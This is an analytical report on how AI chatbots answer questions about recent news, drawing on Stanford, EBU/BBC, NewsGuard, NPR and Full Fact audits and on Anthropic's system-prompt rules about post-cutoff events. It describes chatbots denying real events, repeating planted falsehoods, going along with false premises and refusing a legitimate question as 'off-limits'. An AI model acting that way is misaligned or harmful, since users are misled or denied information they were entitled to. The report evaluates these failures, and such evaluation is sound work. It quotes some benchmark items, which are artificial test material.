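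These scores are high by past standards. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems with search scored about 60 per cent in 2022 and a little over 80 per cent in 2024. The ranking is less informative, partly because GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model after GPT-5.2 came out in December. The BBC also tries to stop AI companies from collecting its pages, which puts companies that comply at a disadvantage in a test built on BBC articles. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, while GPT-5 and Claude almost never did.

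People who ask a chatbot about the news do not usually supply five possible answers. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues gave the chatbots one day's questions both with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9 per cent with the options and about 71 per cent without them. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. Three language models graded the free answers and were instructed to mark replies such as "I could not find" as wrong. The drop therefore includes abstentions as well as false statements, although abstentions do much less harm.

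The main test also made it unlikely or impossible for chatbots to repeat two failures from the Maduro case, skipping the search and denying the event. The date in each question and an instruction to cite sources encouraged a search, and each chatbot cited at least one web page in 85 to 98 per cent of its answers. The questions were also worded as if the event had happened, and denying it was not among the five answer options. The scores are good evidence of how well chatbots find a detail once they search, but not of how often they skip the search or deny the news.

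### Wrong pages and conflicting reports

Most of the errors came from the search. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types. In 38.8 per cent of cases the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7 per cent it had found a page on the right topic with different details. Misreading the correct page accounted for only 3.3 per cent. These shares are approximate, because all three models agreed on just 54.5 per cent of the errors. The search failures also depend on both the search tool and the chatbot's own model, which writes the queries and chooses among the results.

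Outdated information and confused dates accounted for 27 errors, or 1.8 per cent. Suzgun and colleagues think this is an undercount, because some answers based on the wrong page also mixed up dates. In 123 cases, the chatbot favoured its own reasoning or earlier beliefs over the evidence it had found. This type of error is the closest to Gemini 3's disbelief about the year, though it also includes ordinary faulty inference. It made up 21.2 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, about twice the share for any other model, but only about 28 of its 2,100 answers. If Gemini 3 Pro doubted the date during this test, the doubt rarely changed its choice, which fits Kaufman's experience with the same model.

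Some of the answers marked wrong came from disagreement between sources. One question asked what US tariff revenue had reached in the previous year. The BBC had reported $240 billion. Gemini 3 Pro also found figures of $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion, which measured slightly different things, and chose $320 billion. In a conversation, the best reply would have named a source for each figure and mentioned that they differ, but a model can't get credit for that on a multiple-choice test.

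Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79.3 per cent, compared with 88.9 to 91.3 per cent for the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English pages. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10 per cent. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 per cent, while English-language industry sources give 10 to 12 per cent. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, adds that the answers gave little or no sign that the chatbot had switched to a different source.

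The gap has other causes too. The Hindi service carries more local news, which chatbots handle worse in every language, and all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. Even so, the same tone cannot suit both languages, because GPT-5's average in English was above the 83.3 per cent that justified a plain answer in the Varga example, while its average in Hindi was below that level.

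### The same questions with search switched off

Suzgun and colleagues also ran the English questions with search switched off. Accuracy fell from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, as its errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day on 25 questions. GPT-5's fell the least, by 31 percentage points.

Models scored 51 to 61 per cent on questions about events they had never read about. Guessing among five options gives 20 per cent, so a model that either knew an answer or picked at random would have known 39 to 51 per cent of the answers. Models could answer many of the questions without having read the news, because the questions asked for background to the news rather than the news itself. One asked how many viewers the television series *Dawson's Creek* had averaged, and another asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence service. Models could also rule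 out implausible options. Kale's questions about changes of office offered neither kind of help, and models got none of them right without searching.

For hedging, a chatbot's average accuracy matters less than how its accuracy varies between questions. A chatbot without search can often state the background plainly, but it should abstain on that morning's developments. If it treated all the questions alike, it should abstain on all of them, because even 61 per cent accuracy is just below the 62.5 per cent at which a hedged answer becomes worthwhile. The models had to choose an option, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have abstained in conversation.

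Search also helped less in some languages than in others. For GPT-5, it added only 15 points in Hindi, about half the gain in English. A chatbot that has searched should therefore not be equally confident in every language.

### Questions that contain a false detail

Users often misremember the news. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write 100 questions about four days of US and Canadian news, each with one detail of a real story changed. They gave four chatbots these questions with a sixth answer option, such as "Insufficient information to answer", which was the right choice. On ordinary questions from the same days, the four chatbots had scored between 88 and 96 per cent.

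| Chatbot | Chose the right option | Pointed out the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

One of the questions concerned the American civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, who had just died at the age of 84. The altered version stated that Jesse Jackson Jr., his son, had died at 84, and asked for his birth name. The options included these three:

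- A: Jesse Louis Jackson
- D: Jesse Louis Burns, which was the father's name at birth
- F: None of the above, the answer that earned the point

GPT-5 replied that the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. is "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr." and chose A. Even ignoring the false premise, A was wrong, because the name GPT-5 gave was not among the options and the correct choice was F. More seriously, GPT-5 did not mention that Jackson Jr. was alive.

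A helpful person would probably have answered, "It was his father who died, and he was born Jesse Louis Burns." A chatbot that reasoned this way and chose D would get credit for noticing the false detail but lose the point for its answer. The same could happen with a question about how much of Project 2025 the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53 per cent, but that figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The best reply for a reader would give the figure and correct the source, yet choosing "53%" counted as wrong.

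This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the most false details but didn't get the highest score. It pointed out 80 and chose the right option 55 times, so in at least 25 answers it identified the false detail but chose another option. For Claude the number was at least 32. Suzgun and colleagues attribute such cases to the model failing to find the correct alternative or choosing the wrong option after identifying the problem. Some could equally be sensible attempts to answer the question the user meant to ask.

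Grok 4 had the opposite pattern, choosing the right option in at least 11 answers that did not point out the false detail. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that its searches recovered the correct facts even when it missed the false detail. That explanation doesn't fit the scoring well, because a chatbot that had recovered the facts about Jesse Jackson's birth would have chosen D. A simpler explanation is that Grok found nothing matching the question as written and abstained.

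The finding that GPT-5 accepted false premises 64 per cent of the time means that it failed to point out the false detail in 64 of 100 answers. In some of those, it may have chosen the sixth option without explaining why. By the same measure, Grok accepted 41 per cent, although it abstained in at least 11 of those 41 answers. GPT-5's result is still poor, since it chose a wrong option 81 times.

A larger problem is that the ordinary questions did not include "Insufficient information" as a sixth option. A chatbot that always chose it would have scored 100 per cent on the altered questions, and the test would not have shown that the chatbot was useless. Grok's lead may reflect better evidence or a greater readiness to abstain, and only including the sixth option on the ordinary questions could have shown which. Audits built on circulating hoaxes can have the same weakness. Perplexity's denial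 of Maduro's capture is the kind of answer that such tests reward.

The test used few altered questions, all in English, and the alterations were deliberately subtle. Suzgun and colleagues describe the results as suggestive evidence about how robust chatbots are, not as an estimate of how they perform with ordinary users. The test does show that a chatbot can do well on accurate questions and badly on slightly inaccurate ones.

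### How journalists rated whole answers

In a second large study, journalists judged complete answers instead of single facts. The BBC began this work with tests in December 2024. It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and had its own journalists review the answers (Owen, 2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a larger round, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025).

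Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of the four chatbots 30 common questions. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" In each prompt, the broadcaster asked the chatbot to use its own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted the block for the test. In all, 271 journalists rated the answers, including 2,709 answers to the common questions. The journalists called a problem significant if it would materially affect the answer, for example an error that could mislead the reader.

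| Type of significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any type | 45% |
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |

The often-quoted 45 per cent figure includes sourcing problems as well as factual errors. Sourcing was the most common problem, and Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for the other three. The four had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18 to 22 per cent. These figures cannot be compared directly with the later Stanford results to measure progress, because the journalists judged long answers containing many claims, and some of their questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", have no single right answer.

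The BBC rated 362 chatbot answers in one round and 237 in another six months later, which allows a rough comparison. The share with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 per cent. The first fall is unlikely to be chance, but the second could be, given the small samples. The questions and some product versions also changed between rounds.

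The EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But in July 2026 the EBU was still relying on the October 2025 findings, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those findings describe products that are now a year and a half old.

### Stale answers, a denial and a misplaced hedge

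Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems in the EBU study. At the end of May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was pope. He had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office, and Copilot answered a question about Portugal's election with the 2024 results, although the country had voted again in May 2025.

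All of these are confident stale answers. They were much rarer in the Stanford test, possibly because its questions gave the date and asked about a specific new report, while a question like "Who is the Pope?" does neither.

Chatbots also denied some events outright. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they had not been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave Portugal's RTP a similar answer and listed misinformation as a possible reason for the user's "confusion". Seven months later, ChatGPT similarly explained away the capture of Maduro.

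Gemini's training cutoff does not explain its denial well, because the astronauts' troubled mission began in June 2024 and the model behind the free version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, has a cutoff of January 2025. The denial was partly a misreading of the question. RTP had asked about the past, but Gemini answered that no astronauts were stranded at present, which was true by June 2025. The denial was also unusual, since only 16 per cent of all answers to this question had a significant problem other than sourcing, one of the lowest shares in the study.

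Perplexity made a different mistake about the Myanmar earthquake. Soon after the disaster, the United States Geological Survey used a model to estimate the death toll, and the model assigned a 35 per cent probability to a range of 10,000 to 100,000. Perplexity gave Italy's Rai this range and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed", which implies that somebody had counted the dead and was waiting for approval. Even when caution is justified, a hedge can mislead if it expresses the wrong kind of uncertainty. A better answer would have identified the range as an early forecast and then given the latest official count.

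The chatbots refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the first BBC round. In one case, Copilot told Norway's NRK that a widely reported abuse case was "off-limits", which is a refusal based on the topic rather than on an inability to verify recent news. Answers that expressed strong doubt but still addressed the question may not have been counted as refusals, so the low figure does not mean that chatbots seldom hedged.

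### Needless hedges in correct answers

The two studies treat abstentions in four different ways.

| Test | How it treats a chatbot that declines to answer |
|---|---|
| Stanford, five options | No option for declining; an answer without a readable choice is wrong |
| Stanford, free answers | Wrong |
| Stanford, false details | Right |
| EBU and BBC | Counted separately and left out of the ratings |

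None of these scores measures whether a correct answer expresses unnecessary doubt. If a chatbot wrote that Elena Varga "has reportedly resigned, though this remains unconfirmed" a day after her office published her resignation letter, a grader who checked only for the resignation would mark the answer correct.

Chatbots with the same accuracy can differ in how usefully they hedge. In an invented example, three chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. The first states everything plainly, the second hedges every answer, and the third hedges only 20 answers, including its 10 errors. With the payoffs used for Varga's resignation, the first scores 60 points, the second 44 and the third 76. The second is the least useful because it hedges even its correct answers, while the third does better by hedging all its errors and only 10 of its correct answers.

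The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide published with the study, says chatbots should "accurately convey the level of certainty that is warranted", which rules out too much doubt as well as too little. But its list of failures includes an over-confident tone and refusing legitimate questions, not hedging without reason. The journalists could have criticised a needless hedge when they rated context, but they had no separate rating for it.

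To measure needless hedging, graders would need to record how each answer was worded and what a search could have found at the time. They would mark a hedge as needless if reliable reports had already settled the point, and a plain answer as overconfident if they had not. The Stanford team already saved dated questions, answers and citations, which provide much of the necessary material.

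## Audits of how chatbots treat false news claims

The best argument for caution comes from chatbots' replies about events that never happened. The Stanford test made small changes to true stories, but NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots since July 2024 on entirely false claims that were already spreading online. Its best-known finding is that between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots stopped declining to answer and became almost twice as likely to repeat a false claim. If the first change caused the second, declining to answer had been protecting readers.

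### How NewsGuard words and scores its prompts

For each round of NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten claims from NewsGuard's catalogue of provably false claims and put each one to every chatbot in three wordings. Suppose one false claim is that Elena Varga has been arrested. A neutral prompt would be "Has Elena Varga been arrested?" A leading prompt would assume the arrest happened, as in "Why was Elena Varga arrested?" A malicious prompt would ask for material to spread the claim, such as "Write a news report on Elena Varga's arrest." With ten chatbots, this gives 300 replies a round.

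The analysts sort the replies into debunks, which refute the claim, non-responses, and misinformation. A reply that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it does so "only with a caveat urging caution". An earlier NewsGuard audit of Russian disinformation counted hedged replies separately. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives its results for 570 prompts: 152 plain repetitions, 29 repetitions with a disclaimer, 144 refusals and 245 debunks. Only 16 per cent of the repetitions carried a disclaimer, so counting hedged replies as misinformation would have made little difference at that time.

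The published totals for non-responses also combine different kinds of replies, including those that cite a knowledge cutoff and refusals to discuss a sensitive subject. Only the replies that cite a cutoff are directly relevant to how chatbots handle recent events.

The wording of a prompt has a large effect on how often chatbots make errors. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports a NewsGuard test of Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot. The error rate was about 10 per cent for neutral prompts, 60 per cent for leading ones and 80 per cent for malicious ones. The average, 50 per cent, is five times the rate for neutral prompts, which just ask whether a story is true.

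NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the malicious prompts on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test for misuse. But a chatbot that writes a fake news report on request may have had everything it needed to refute the claim, and making it hedge more about recent events would not solve that problem. Neutral and leading prompts are more relevant to hedging.

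### From August 2024 to August 2025

According to NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18 per cent of replies, gave a non-response in 31 per cent and debunked the claim in 51 per cent. A year later, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported repetition in 35 per cent of replies and no non-responses, which leaves 65 per cent for debunks. In a round of 300 replies, non-responses would fall from 93 to zero, while repetitions would rise from 54 to 105 and debunks from 153 to 195.

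NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". It says chatbots that once cited a cutoff or refused to answer now search the web, where propagandists have planted false stories, and treat unreliable sites as credible. The company also publishes a broader failure rate that counts both non-responses and repeated false claims. By that measure the chatbots improved, with the rate falling from 49 to 35 per cent. The NewsGuard (2025) press release includes both numbers, under a subheading reporting that the average fail rate had doubled.

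Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on the penalty for a false answer. Under the scoring used for Varga's resignation, a plain right answer earns 1 point and a plain wrong one loses 3. If debunks count as right answers and repetitions as wrong ones, the chatbots scored −3 per 100 prompts in August 2024 and −40 in August 2025. The later chatbots would score higher if a repetition lost less than 0.82 points. Most people would probably set the penalty for spreading a hoax above that, so on these two months alone the earlier chatbots' caution looks worthwhile.

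### Whether less abstention caused more falsehoods

Two months of data are a poor basis for judging a trend, so the table adds nine other rounds from NewsGuard's monthly reports, including those for September through December 2024 and for March, April and July 2025. The last column gives the share of answers, excluding non-responses, that repeated the false claim.

| Round | Repeated | Non-response | Debunked | Repeated, as a share of answers given |
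|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
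| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

August 2024 had one of the two lowest repetition rates in the table, so later months look bad by comparison. If NewsGuard had made its anniversary comparison a month earlier, it could have reported that repetition fell from 30 to 20 per cent while debunks rose from 41 to 75 per cent. Non-responses also fell steeply over that year.

Yearly averages are less sensitive to the choice of month than a comparison of two Augusts. The average non-response rate fell from 23.6 per cent in the six rounds of 2024 to 8.1 per cent in the five rounds of 2025. Debunks rose from 50.1 to 63.4 per cent, and repetitions rose from 26.3 to 28.5 per cent. The rise in debunks therefore equals about six-sevenths of the fall in non-responses. With the Varga payoffs, the average score rises from about −29 to −22 per 100 prompts, whereas it falls between the two Augusts.

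A drop in non-responses does not fully explain some increases in how often chatbots repeated false claims. The non-response rate was the same in October and December 2024, but the repetition rate rose from 25 to 40 per cent. Between July and August 2025, the repetition rate rose by 15 percentage points while the non-response rate fell by 5, so the drop could account for at most 5 points of the rise.

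The choice of claims is a likely reason that the rate varies from month to month. Each of the ten claims accounts for a tenth of the replies, so replacing one hoax that every chatbot debunks with one that they all repeat would raise the share of replies that repeat a false claim by 10 percentage points. NewsGuard suggested that chatbots did well in July 2025 because there were fewer fast-moving stories that month, so the news could also explain part of the result in a bad month.

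Chatbots gained web access in the same period that they began to answer more questions, so the effects of searching and of abstaining less are hard to separate. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), both changes made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts and more likely to spread falsehoods on others. The companies also replaced the underlying models during the year. ChatGPT, for example, went from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

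The technology news site The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. Perplexity already answered every prompt in 2024 and had always been a search product, so neither fewer non-responses nor the addition of search can explain Perplexity's change. Almost half of 30 prompts is about 14 repetitions, more than a quarter of the 51 added across all ten chatbots.

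NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It licenses its database of false claims to AI companies and sells them tests of their models, which it says have cut failures by two-thirds or more. It also sells source ratings, and the finding that chatbots cannot tell good sources from bad ones helps promote them. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and NewsGuard publishes monthly results that weaken its own headline, but it is a reason to rely on the counts more than on NewsGuard's explanation of them.

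Less abstention probably caused some additional falsehoods, since some of the prompts that chatbots used to decline must now get wrong answers, but there is no evidence in the series that it caused the whole 17-point rise. The audits also test only false claims, so a chatbot that denied all news would get a perfect score.

NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly audits. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots, including one running GPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time. That rate is lower than in August 2025 and about the same as the 2025 average. The public summary does not give the shares of debunks and non-responses, and the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no rates. The available figures therefore don't show whether chatbots have begun to abstain again.

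### Chatbots, search summaries and ordinary search results

A joint test with the American public radio network NPR had more favourable results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each story, and in mid-July 2026 they asked six chatbots with web access the 30 questions.

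The six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

This success rate is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 65 per cent from August 2025, and the increase may not reflect better chatbots. The NPR test did not use malicious prompts, the type that produced the most errors in the Le Chat test. Some of its stories were also more than six months old, which gave fact-checkers plenty of time to publish corrections, whereas NewsGuard tests claims in the month in which they spread. All the NPR questions were in English, while *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots repeated a false claim or failed to respond more than half the time in Russian and in Chinese.

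NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, a comparison most other audits leave out. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. A page with one accurate article and nine false ones would pass, even if the reader never opened the accurate one. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed on most, and those from the search engine DuckDuckGo fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half. A missing summary has much the same effect on the reader as an abstention. Bing abstained more often than Google in this sense, but the summaries it did show were still wrong more often, which suggests that it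 wasn't abstaining on the right questions.

After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This prevents those errors, but it also rules out a useful summary and doesn't help with new hoaxes. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links.

How well a chatbot handles false claims seems to depend a good deal on the sources it finds. NPR found that state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

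### Caveats that come too late

NPR checked whether each reply began with an accurate answer, analysed the claim correctly at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It labelled replies that met only some of these criteria "muddled". This category can include replies that repeat a falsehood and later cast doubt on it, which NewsGuard's categories do not distinguish.

One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from the French magazine *Le Point* and began to give the details. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it could not find confirmation from either government "in public reporting yet". *Le Point* had never published the story. It came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread.

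The main error here was the attribution, which gave an invented story the authority of a real magazine, although naming a source normally protects the reader. The caveat was true but misleading, because the word "yet" suggests that officials might later confirm a figure that nobody had reported. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse an answer that makes the reader scroll past repeated disinformation to reach them.

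ChatGPT handled a similar problem better. Asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data. This reply also casts doubt on a report, but it gives a specific reason that readers can check.

### The same claims before and after a fact check

A chatbot may answer a question about a claim differently once fact-checkers have published an article on it, because they produce some of the evidence that chatbots need. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this in an analysis published in August 2026. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

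Full Fact lists 39 major errors from the first five months, some of which involve several models. Thirty-three came before the fact check and six after it. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken aeroplane window as real, and all three corrected themselves after Full Fact's article appeared. Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. Two Gemini models kept treating an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission.

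The drop from 33 to six probably overstates the effect of the fact checks. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions or an error rate for either stage. Some improvement would also have happened by chance, because chatbots give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot randomly gets a question wrong 30 per cent of the time. If researchers repeat the question only after wrong answers, 70 per cent of the new answers will be right, even if nothing has changed online. A fair comparison would also need claims that nobody had fact-checked in the meantime.

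More direct evidence that the articles helped comes from Grok and one Gemini model, which cited Full Fact's work when they corrected their answers about a fake picture of burning ambulances and an invented confrontation in Parliament. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a controlled test in which researchers gave models each claim with summaries of relevant articles by the American fact-checker PolitiFact. On a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance across the different verdicts, the best combination reached 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. Models can evidently use a fact check when they have one, but these results don't show that they can check claims reliably without one.

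OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's method. The reporters had used the companies' developer interfaces instead of the consumer apps, and two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. OpenAI added that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. This objection is relevant to 27 of the 33 errors before publication, which concerned a picture or video. Identifying a photograph is also a different task from checking whether a minister has resigned. Google said that when it tried the claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online, so the result does not show what the website would have answered earlier.

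Two of the errors involved too much doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and did so again after the fact check. Grok at first attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact's article appeared, it dropped the quotation but wrote that Mamdani was not the mayor, although he had taken office only that January.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a separate project, suggests that outdated facts may be a more common problem than hoaxes. Full Fact asked several chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive political questions, but some presented outdated policies or figures as current.

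### The first hours of a story

False stories often spread online unchallenged at first, because inventing one takes minutes and checking it takes hours or days. Talbot and Olson (2025) traced one example in *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's report for June 2025. During the war between Israel and Iran, social media users posted a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that seemed to show a Chinese cargo plane over Iran. They took it as proof that China was secretly sending military aid. The British newspaper *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au then ran the story.

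NewsGuard checked the flight histories of the Cargolux planes said to have landed in Iran and found that none had entered the country. Flightradar24 confirmed this, and Cargolux denied the story on its website. Yet when NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared, six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X wrote that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing.

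Here the chatbots relied on reputable outlets, so a list of trusted sites would not have prevented the error. The reports all rested on the same misread flight data, so they were not independent. Talbot and Olson point out that a chatbot cannot telephone an airline to check. However, it could have accurately written that *The Telegraph* had reported the flight based on tracking data and, once the airline's denial was online, included that too.

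A lack of news reports counts more against a story as time passes. Suppose a rumour that Varga has resigned is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, a major news agency has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it within ten minutes and a 90 per cent chance within three hours. If it is false, the chance of a mistaken report is 1 per cent within ten minutes and 2 per cent within three hours. After ten minutes with no agency report, the probability that Varga has resigned is still about 45 per cent, so a chatbot should call the resignation "unconfirmed". After three hours with no report, the probability is about 9 per cent, and the chatbot should write that the resignation probably did not happen.

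If an agency has reported it, the probability is above 95 per cent in both cases. A chatbot should therefore be cautious about both true and false stories in the first minutes, but should soon give a clearer answer either way. To do this, it has to know when the rumour began as well as what its search returned.

When an event is large enough, even a brief lack of news coverage is strong evidence that it did not happen. In *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (26 June 2026), Tom's Guide reported that the search engine's AI had announced the death of a living president. Every major news organisation would cover such a death within minutes, so a single check for that coverage should have been enough to stop the answer. An error like this can come from a hoax or joke on a web page, in which case better source selection would help. It can also come from a model garbling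 an accurate page, which calls for checking the finished answer against that page.

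## What developers instruct their models to say about events after the cutoff

A developer can change how a chatbot treats recent news without retraining it, by adding an instruction to the system prompt. When a company publishes these instructions with dates, readers can see what it wanted the model to do and when. An instruction not to do something also suggests that the model had been doing it, though companies write some rules as a precaution.

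Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) reproduces the core instructions for Claude's website and mobile apps from July 2024 to April 2026, and newer ones are on separate pages. The prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Those companies have to write their own rule about recent events or rely on Claude's training, and researchers who use the API test Claude without Anthropic's rule.

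| Date of prompt | Model | Instruction about events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | No specific rule |
| 9 September 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Never call them unverified or rumours; just give the cutoff date |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude Sonnet 3.5, new version | Never imply that they are unverified, alleged or inaccurate; discuss them without confirming or denying |
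| 24 February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Tell the user that Claude can't know either way |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | The same, and neither agree nor deny |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Search, without asking permission |
| 19 November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Avoid agreeing or denying; tell the user that they can turn on search |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with more explicit warnings |
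| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Neither confirm nor deny what Claude can't verify without search |

The rules differ by model as well as by date. Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt of 15 October 2025 still had the rule from May, two weeks after Sonnet 4.5's prompt had replaced it with an instruction to search.

### The ban on calling news unverified

In July 2024, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 the current date and its cutoff, April 2024, and told it to answer as a highly informed person from April 2024 would when talking to someone from the present. Anthropic's cutoff rule in 2026 still opens with a version of that comparison. The comparison describes the model's position well, since such a person would know that time had passed and would probably believe a visitor who reported an election result. But it doesn't specify what the model should write when a user mentions news the model has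 never seen.

The September prompt added that, when asked about events after its cutoff, Claude "never claims they are unverified or rumors" and "just informs the human about its cutoff date". This instruction had Claude state the limit of its own knowledge instead of judging the reports. That made sense because, according to the same prompt, Claude had no access to search, so it could only be right by luck if it called a story unverified.

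Anthropic does not explain why it added the rule. Some real events in the summer of 2024, such as Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, would have seemed unlikely in April, so users may well have been getting replies that treated them as rumours.

The September rule applied to "purported events or news stories", and "purported" itself casts doubt. The October version dropped the word. It also told Claude not to imply that an event was unverified, or write that it had only allegedly happened or that the report was inaccurate, none of which the September wording had ruled out.

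In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the instruction to "just" give the cutoff date, which would have made for poor conversation. Someone who lost their home in last week's earthquake and wants help with an insurance claim does not need to hear when Claude's training data ends. The new instruction let Claude discuss such an event as the user presented it, "without ever confirming or denying that the events occurred", and without repeating its cutoff. With the US presidential election two weeks away, Anthropic also told Claude not to speculate about current events, especially elections.

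The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 had a similar ban, and its caveats could take up no more than one sentence of any reply. It was also told to avoid mentioning both its cutoff and its possible mistakes in the same reply. Few later texts limit caution so precisely, though the 2026 prompts ask for brief caveats.

A second Haiku 3.5 prompt, for conversations with images, covers events in the thinly covered months just before the cutoff, such as Donald Trump's election in November 2024. Claude was to answer questions about them and add that its information might be limited. The dates on Anthropic's page are not fully reliable, since this prompt is listed under 22 October 2024 but gives a cutoff of early December 2024 and mentions Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

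### From a ban on doubt to neither agreeing nor denying

The ban on casting doubt was still in the prompt of 22 November 2024 but not in the one for Claude Sonnet 3.7 three months later. Anthropic may have trained the habit out of the new model, which would have made the ban unnecessary. It may also have judged that the wording "can't know either way" was enough. Claude still had to warn users who asked about very recent events that it might "hallucinate".

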